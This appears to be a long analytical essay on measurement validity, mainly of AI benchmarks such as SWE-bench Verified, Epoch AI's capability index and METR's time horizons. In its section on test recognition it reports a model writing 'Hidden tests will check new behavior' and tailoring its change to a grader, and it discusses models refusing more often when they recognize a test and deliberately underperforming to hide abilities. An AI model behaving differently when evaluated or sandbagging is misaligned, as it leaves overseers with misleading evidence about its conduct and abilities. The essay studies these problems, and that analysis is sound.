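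Researchers can also compare answers with what people do. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a finding that the chance of leaving a job or a home rises almost evenly as people's satisfaction with it falls. This shows that the answers carry real information. It would also show that the steps on the scale are equal, but only if equal drops in satisfaction add equally to the chance of leaving, which nobody has established. Economists can avoid part of the problem by using natural experiments, such as a reform that affects some regions and not others, because the resulting estimates are harder to reverse than most.

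More evidence of these kinds would not settle the dispute about awareness, because researchers could know exactly how people rate clarity and still not know what clarity indicates. They need cases in which clarity and awareness might not match. For example, an experimenter could leave a blurred circle on the screen for several seconds. A volunteer would be fully aware of it by ordinary standards, and if she still rated it lower than a sharp circle, the rating would seem to reflect how the circle looks. But Skóra and colleagues could answer that she is less aware of its exact shape, so this test would persuade only people who already agree with Michel.

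A better test would use a prediction the theories disagree on. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a perception becomes conscious when the person represents herself as having it. The same perception of a shape could then be more or less conscious, depending on what happens elsewhere in the brain. This can't happen if awareness is just intensity, precision and stability. Experimenters could look for a brain disturbance that makes people report seeing less but identify the shapes as quickly and accurately as before. They would also have to rule out that the disturbance only made people more cautious about what they report, as Fahrenfort's punishments did.

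## What benchmarks for AI systems measure

People who test AI systems can set a task and check the result, whereas researchers who study happiness mostly have to rely on what people tell them. AI testers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. A language model (a system such as ChatGPT that produces text) gets a point whenever its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The score is an indication, and inferring the measurement outcome "this model is good at mathematical reasoning" from it requires further assumptions.

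Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the assumptions and I is the conclusion. Stronger conclusions need more assumptions. To conclude that a model would score about the same on more problems of the same type, a researcher has to assume that it didn't train on these ones, that they are a random sample of the type, and that there are enough of them. To conclude that it is good at mathematical reasoning, she also has to assume that word problems represent mathematical reasoning fairly and that the model would do as well on other reasonable tests of it.

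These assumptions can fail if the tasks cover only part of the capability, if the score depends on something else, such as memorized answers or faulty grading, or if the test conditions change what the model does. All three problems occurred with SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of how well AI systems write software.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, comes from a real request to fix or improve one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code. It doesn't see the tests used to judge its work, some of which check that the change does what it should and others that nothing else has broken. Many of the problems turned out to be vague or to have unfair tests, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench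 Verified (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024)), and other companies soon reported their scores on it too.

The coverage was narrow from the start. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "flawed", notes that all the problems come from those 12 Python projects. Somebody had already noticed and described each problem. Software engineers also work in other languages and have to decide what is worth building, so even a perfect score would leave much of their job untested.

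In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task, for example, was to make a diagram-drawing program show what type of data each variable holds. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include.

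About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining gap would be a poor measure of how much better at programming they could become.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the request did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project's developers had added this option around that time. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. For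 one problem, Gemini reproduced the fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

Unfair tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, the problems left are largely ones where remembering the answer helps most, so differences between the best models' scores increasingly reflect what they were trained on. OpenAI still thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Similarly, Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed badly only at high temperatures.

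OpenAI goes further and concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development, but its evidence supports a weaker claim. It showed that models had memorized some answers and that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score. It now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization.

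### What a failed task shows

When a model fails a task, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have got it to use a capability it has. AI researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Part of that work is building the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and see the results. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. If the same model scores higher after such an upgrade, the model has not improved, so a score always describes a model together with a scaffold.

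A model's score can also depend on how it formats its answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that about a fifth of the benchmarks it reviewed require a special format, such as the data format JSON, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. A model that solves an equation but misplaces a bracket gets the same zero as one that can't do algebra. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting models retry.

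Instructions can change which model ranks higher. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with those from an earlier project, HELM. HELM showed models a few solved examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed none. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 on four benchmarks that required a short answer in exactly the right form, and 0.74 on ten others. These averages are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, but Desai and colleagues thought the difference serious enough to drop the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

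Testing a model only once on each problem can also mislead, because a model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will usually appear unable to solve it, yet has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Someone who wants a reliable assistant should care about the 5%, but a criminal using the model to break into a computer can keep trying, so someone worried about that should care about the 96%.

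A fair success is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that the model lacks it. Testers who claim that a model can't do something have to show that they tried hard to elicit it, and even then someone may soon find a better method.

### When a model recognizes a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. A learner who checks her mirrors every few seconds during a driving test may not do so a month later. A model can also detect signs that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 was deciding whether to add the "edit_only" option, it wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It added the option, which the request did not clearly call for, because it expected a grader to look for it. A programmer who sent the same request in ordinary work might not have wanted the option.

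Whether a model recognizes tests matters most when testers want to know what it is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognizes a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of the requests in a safety benchmark as tests, it will refuse about 97% of them overall. If it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will comply with 10% of real users' dangerous requests, more than three times the rate in the benchmark. Repeating the benchmark would give the same 97%, so the result would be reliable but would overstate how often the model refuses in ordinary use.

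A test of ability is less distorted when the model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that solves a hard problem because it knows the answer will be graded has still solved it, although it may put in less effort elsewhere. A model could also do badly on purpose if it had a reason to hide an ability, which is another reason that a failure may not show a lack of ability.

Testers can make their tasks look more like real ones, for example by copying them from ordinary use. They can also compare how a model behaves on tasks where it mentions a test and on tasks where it doesn't. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the tasks that look most artificial may also differ from the rest in other ways. Thermometer makers did not face this problem, because mercury expands the same way whether or not anyone is observing it.

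### How benchmark makers defend their tests

The three faults of SWE-bench Verified were found because many people used it and OpenAI paid for an audit. To learn how carefully researchers design benchmarks in general, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed these down by keyword, then by automatic screening, then by hand, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445 benchmarks.

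| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35% |
| Used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty of scores | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of things that people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are harder for language models.

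These figures describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and a benchmark can measure something well even if its makers never argue that it does. The reviewers also had to make judgment calls, and when two of them read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, if nearly half of benchmark makers offer no evidence of validity, users have to look for it themselves.

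Bean and colleagues think GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics problems, though models have probably been trained on some of the questions, since they do markedly worse on new ones of the same kind. They are more doubtful of the broader claim that the score measures logical reasoning. The problems also test reading, and nobody has worked out how much of their difficulty comes from reading and how much from reasoning.

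### Whether reasoning and knowledge come apart

Desai and colleagues looked at scores instead of papers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to format, leaving 48. Following Campbell and Fiske, they then asked whether benchmarks for the same thing rank the models alike, and whether benchmarks for different things rank them less alike.

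The capability benchmarks passed the first check and mostly failed the second. Two reasoning benchmarks usually ranked the AI models in much the same way, but so did a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Only summarization benchmarks ranked them differently. Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers, using the Rasch model to predict answers they had held back. For a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, giving each AI model two abilities instead of one improved predictive accuracy by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement for two reasoning benchmarks was 0.016, so by this measure a reasoning benchmark differed no more from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

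Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those meant to measure the same thing often ranked models very differently, and some correlations were near zero or negative for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. The tests may be at fault, but "bias" may also cover several things that aren't correlated with each other.

The scoring method had a large effect on how benchmarks ranked the models. When Desai and colleagues predicted how similarly two benchmarks would rank them, a shared answer format was about twice as good a predictor as a shared topic. When they distinguished formats only by whether another AI model had graded the answers, a shared topic no longer improved the prediction. Campbell and Fiske had found the same thing among schoolchildren who rated one another.

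BBQ, a benchmark that companies often use to test for bias, seemed to measure reasoning more than bias. It includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias benchmarks did. If a company reports only this score, a rise may mean that its model reasons better but is just as prejudiced as before.

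The method can also confirm a distinction between traits. Researchers introduced tests of over-refusal to catch models that turn down harmless requests, and models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on these tests. Desai and colleagues needed two separate traits to predict the answers well, as the test makers had expected.

### Two tests of validity that seem to disagree

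In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked a similar question about what he calls economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional writing or customer service for a bank. A company choosing a model might expect to learn something from these that it couldn't learn from academic tests. Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations (many were the same model at different settings) and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. His main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

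In his structural test, Zhu looked for factors, which are patterns of scores that rise and fall together. When he divided the shared variation among three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of it and closely followed release date, since newer models did better on nearly everything. He then removed the effect of release date and tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own, but they did not. A second factor had to account for more variation than expected in random data, which here meant a value above 1.57, and it reached only 0.91.

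For his predictive test, he hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, and the improvement was too consistent to be due to which models happened to be in his sample. This suggested that one number isn't enough, contrary to the result of the structural test.

The two tests of validity answer different questions, although Zhu presents their results as a disagreement. The structural test required a large, separate pattern, which is hard to detect with 96 cases, whereas the predictive test could register a small gain. That gain was slightly larger for the eight academic benchmarks than for the four economic ones, so it shows that the twelve together contain more than one dimension, not that economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Zhu acknowledges that testing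 the latter would have required hiding all four economic benchmarks at once. The result also depended on the prediction method, because the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less well overall.

### Bad tests or one general ability

Both studies found that benchmarks with different names rank models in much the same way. One explanation is that the tests are poor, and a "reasoning" benchmark really measures knowledge or skill at multiple-choice questions. Another is that the tests are fine and models have something like a general ability, which grows as companies train larger models on more data.

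A third possibility is that the abilities are distinct but happen to grow together, as shoe size and reading ability do in children. Suppose two benchmarks each measure a model's general level plus a separate skill, and each separate skill has a variance of 1. In a group of old and new models whose general level has a variance of 4, the benchmarks will correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. Among models from the same month, the general level might have a variance of only 0.5, and the correlation would then fall to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, even though the tests and the skills are the same.

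Removing the effect of date or size is therefore a useful check, though results so far are mixed. When Zhu did this, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the real change could have been anywhere from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. He also describes Ryan Kearns's study of an older leaderboard, where controlling for model scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48, so some of the agreement comes from mixing small and large models, but much of it remains.

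In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) suspected that rankings were distorted because some developers train their models on material that resembles a popular test and others don't. So they gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Without this training, two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order. With it, the average was 88%, and a single component explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%.

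This looks like good evidence for a general ability that uneven preparation had partly hidden. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so their shared format might explain the agreement, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use that format. They measured how well the models, after only basic training, could predict the next words in articles from 2025, which none of them could have seen. This ranked the models in nearly the same order as the benchmarks did after the extra training.

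But all of their models were small by the standards of leading companies, and the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest. With such a range, we should expect one dimension to dominate even if there are several abilities. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other no better than with benchmarks on other subjects. Afterwards, they agreed clearly better with each other than with the rest. This is only one pair, but it suggests that equal preparation can bring out a separate mathematical ability as well as a general one.

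Researchers could learn more about whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities by testing many models of similar size and date on each capability in several formats. More correlations from mixed groups of models won't settle the question. If, among similar models, scores on the reasoning benchmarks still correlated with one another but no longer with scores on the knowledge benchmarks, the two abilities would be distinct. If scores correlated only between benchmarks that shared a format, the correlations would reflect the format rather than the abilities.

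Experiments would be better still, because researchers can copy a model exactly and change one thing about it. Trendler thought psychologists would never have that kind of control. For example, researchers could let one copy look up facts. Its score on a knowledge benchmark should rise, and if its score on a reasoning benchmark rose just as much, the reasoning benchmark would mostly be testing knowledge. They could also train a copy on mathematics alone and see which other scores improved.

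Either approach requires models' answers to individual questions, which most benchmark makers discard after computing a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these answers should be the norm, and introduces a public collection of over 10 million answers from 444 models. Totals can't show why models fail, so two benchmarks can have the same average score and rank models similarly even when models fail them for quite different reasons.

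### Whether a good ranking is enough

Some researchers think benchmarks can work without any of this. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of Zhang's co-authors, has made the best-known case for them, in a book and in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He accepts nearly every criticism, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and that researchers broke the rules of statistics by testing on the same public data for years. But he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked anyway.

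Hardt's main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs had to say what a photograph showed. It was central to the rapid progress in computer vision in the 2010s. It was an odd definition of seeing, since 120 of its 1,000 categories were breeds of dog. When other researchers later collected new photographs in the same way, the programs did 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking even held on ImageNot, a dataset whose makers tried to make it as different from ImageNet as they could. He concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking, not its scores.

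An engineer who wants to know which of two designs is better needs only a ranking. She doesn't have to define "image classification", just as people could use a thermoscope to find the warmer of two rooms without a theory of heat. Her evidence is that the ranking stays the same elsewhere. This is a form of validation, but a much less demanding one than Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

Hardt himself thinks language models have weakened this defence. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models can seem better than another for this reason alone. Combining many benchmarks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A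 has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed.

His group's remedy is the equal preparation that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves mathematically that, under mild conditions, developers who know that every model will get the same tuning have no better strategy than one that leads to a ranking by underlying quality. A drawback is that the remedy ranks models by what they could do after more training, while a person who uses a chatbot as it comes wants to know what it does now. Some companies also don't let outsiders train their models.

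An older complaint comes from people who want benchmarks validated the way psychologists validate tests. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can represent a task only if the task is well specified, and that tests of general language understanding don't meet this condition because nobody can say what a fair sample of "everything" would contain. Bean and Desai and their colleagues draw on the same tradition and want makers to say what a benchmark measures and show that it doesn't measure something else.

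The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different uses in mind. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which program classifies images better, but not about how often a program will be wrong. They also describe a weather benchmark on which a program called GraphCast beat the best conventional forecasts on several measures. GraphCast tends to blur its forecasts for later days, which hedges against large errors, and the usual scores penalize it too little for missing a rare storm. Researchers can learn from such a ranking which methods are promising, but an official who issues storm warnings needs to know how well a program predicts rare storms.

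Rankings also don't show a model's absolute level of performance. A hospital wants to know how often a model will miss a dangerous drug interaction, and the best of ten models may still miss too many. A government can learn little from a model's rank about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Hardt's defence is weakest for safety. It depends on rankings that carry over from one benchmark to another, and Desai and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks with the same purpose rank models in different orders. A company that chooses the least biased model on one benchmark may find it among the most biased on another, and will have to ask what each benchmark measures to decide which result to believe.

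## Scales of AI ability and the meaning of their units

A ranking can show that this year's best AI model is better than last year's, but not whether the improvement was larger than the one the year before. People need that comparison to say that AI progress is speeding up, and it requires a scale whose steps are at least roughly equal. Researchers often use one of two scales. The first combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number. The second expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take skilled people.

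### Combining many benchmarks into one number

No single benchmark covers many years of progress. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test such as WinoGrande. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect easy and hard benchmarks through the models that took several of them. The research group Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that

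score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is large if a small difference in ability makes a big difference to the score. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve from the Rasch model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to those scores, so nobody had to say in advance how hard any benchmark was.

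The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point on its index is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

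This choice is as harmless as the choice of 0 and 100 for ice and boiling water, because it doesn't affect which gaps are larger than others. The logistic curve does affect that, as it does in the Rasch model. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve treats scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% as equally spaced. The Cauchy curve, which also rises from 0 to 1 but flattens out much more slowly, spaces them differently:

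| Rise in score | Gain in ability, logistic curve | Gain in ability, Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Results from many AI models and benchmarks can help to choose between curves, but only if the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this assumption dubious. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the AI models, as in Mokken's statistical models. According to the essay, though, another curve would change the details of the index more than its outline.

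The gaps also depend on which results go into the calculation. In Ho and colleagues' figures, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 4 times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In later figures from Epoch AI, it is nearly 5 times as large (20 points compared with 4.2). Changing the unit alone would not have changed this ratio. The difference between the two ratios is well within the margin of error, since GPT-4's score could be anywhere from about 115 to 133. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even if no model answered any new questions.

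### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gets its measure of difficulty from people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software and AI research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits this curve to each model's results:

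P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the logarithm of the odds of success is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The odds are then about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 0.77.

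| Time the task takes people | Probability that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.77 |
| 2 hours | 0.65 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 |
| 8 hours | 0.35 |
| 16 hours | 0.23 |

Someone who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time can give it only tasks of up to about 48 minutes.

An hour of human work has a meaning that a point on Epoch AI's index lacks. A four-hour task would take people four hours even if no AI model had ever attempted it, and an employer can compare it with her staff's work. The equation is much like the Rasch model, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the answers.

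METR has to assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI models, and that each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty. People may need ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, which a computer does instantly. On METR's tasks, models do fail more often as the tasks get longer, though length explains only part of the variation in how often they fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

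The link between task length and difficulty also varies with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpret images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should be a decent guide to how long a job takes an engineer, and METR doesn't know why it didn't predict success there.

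### How exact a time horizon is

The original paper found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The horizons of particular models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

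Its successor Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR (2026) examined how much that figure depended on the analysis. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures makes it steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

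The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026 it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, so it can't say precisely how far the strongest models exceed that.

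METR also warns that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The people METR timed were skilled but, like new employees, didn't know the project. The tasks also had clear instructions and results that a computer could check. Models do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### When one number combines several abilities

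Both scales assign each model one number, even if the model is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models often did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Combining coding and vision into one number requires weighting them against each other, and the choice of benchmarks determines the weights.

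*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines what such a number represents and compares two kinds of statistical model fitted to benchmark results. Social scientists use factor models, as Zhu did. These models ignore the size of each AI model (how many adjustable numbers it contains), and the main "ability" they find is often just a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't allow for errors in the benchmarks, such as wrong answers in the scoring key.

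Kearns combines the two in a model where size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. He fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. His model described the results more simply than the factor model and, unlike the factor model, had no single dominant factor that followed size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the scaling-law model did.

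Size and computing power don't provide a good unit of ability. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises evenly with the logarithm of the computation used in training, but the rate differed across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Ten times as much computation added between 0.28 and 0.46 units.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for several abilities within individual benchmarks. It uses a multidimensional item response model. In a common version with two abilities, the probability of a correct answer is

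P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's two abilities, d reflects the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ show how much the question depends on each ability. Ai2 used answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six of them for general reasoning and ten for safety. It didn't tell the program which was which. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

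Some benchmarks measured both safety and reasoning. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Performance on the harmful requests was related mostly to safety, and performance on the harmless ones to reasoning. If the two types counted equally, a model that handled 90% of the harmful requests and 60% of the harmless ones correctly would get the same 75% as a model with the opposite results. In HarmBench, the questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the others. Like Desai and colleagues, Ai2 found that the bias benchmark BBQ depends more on reasoning than on safety.

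The most surprising case is WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. Models that were better at reasoning got lower scores, because Ai2 gives credit when a model fails to supply the dangerous knowledge. A weak model can therefore look safe because it doesn't know the answer.

Ai2's result is good evidence that safety and reasoning are different abilities among these models. It doesn't show that AI models have exactly two abilities, because the program could find only what the 16 benchmarks tested. Ho and colleagues cite a similar analysis of Epoch AI's data by Greg Burnham, who also found two dimensions. His first was general ability, but his second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

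### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 a year compared with 0.35 in Ho and colleagues' units. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found a speed-up in three, including METR's time horizon. The speed-up seems to have come with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The measure that showed no speed-up comes from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

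Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated progress at a constant rate, they wrongly found a speed-up 38% of the time on average. Even if the scores contained no error, people could still disagree about whether ability had begun to improve faster.

The best score to date only rises, so we can always stretch or squeeze the scale until it rises at a constant rate. For example, progress on the index has been steady if each point above the April 2024 level represents about half as much ability as a point below it. A claim that the best models are improving faster than before compares gains on different parts of the scale, so some rescaling that keeps scores in the same order will always make it false.

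The choice of unit matters even more for time horizons. A horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight in equal periods accelerates when measured in hours but grows at a constant rate when measured in doublings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that if ability rose evenly with hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress put together, which few people would accept. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizons before looking for acceleration, so it found that the doublings have been coming faster.

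That is a definite claim about hours and months, and whether it is true of METR's tasks doesn't depend on what ability is. It may be all an employer needs if she only wants to know how long a task she can hand over. But it is a claim about ability only if each doubling is an equal step in ability.

The index and the horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their scale to the logarithm of the horizon explains 85% of the variation, and that each additional unit of ability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. The index gets its steps from an assumed curve and the horizon from human working time, so their agreement is some reason to take those steps seriously. But both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest to improve AI, so they could share a distortion.

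Other claims about speed depend only on the order of the scores and the models' release dates. By Epoch AI's figures, the first downloadable model to outscore GPT-4 came out 16 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and a downloadable model outscored it seven months later. Rescaling the scores would not affect the claim that downloadable models were catching up faster, as long as the order stayed the same. The claim could still be wrong, because the scores' margins of error make it uncertain which downloadable model passed GPT-4 first.

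Comparing companies could show whether a speed-up is more than a feature of the scale. If the scale produced the speed-up, companies would speed up on reaching the same score, even if they reached it on different dates. Suppose instead that two companies both double their rate of progress in the same month, when one is at 130 points and the other at 120. Shrinking the points above 130 makes the first company's progress steady, but the second still speeds up at 120. Shrinking the points above 120 makes the first company appear to slow down earlier, when it passed 120. No rescaling makes both steady, so something besides the scale must have changed that month.

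Forecasts are less secure than claims about the past. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

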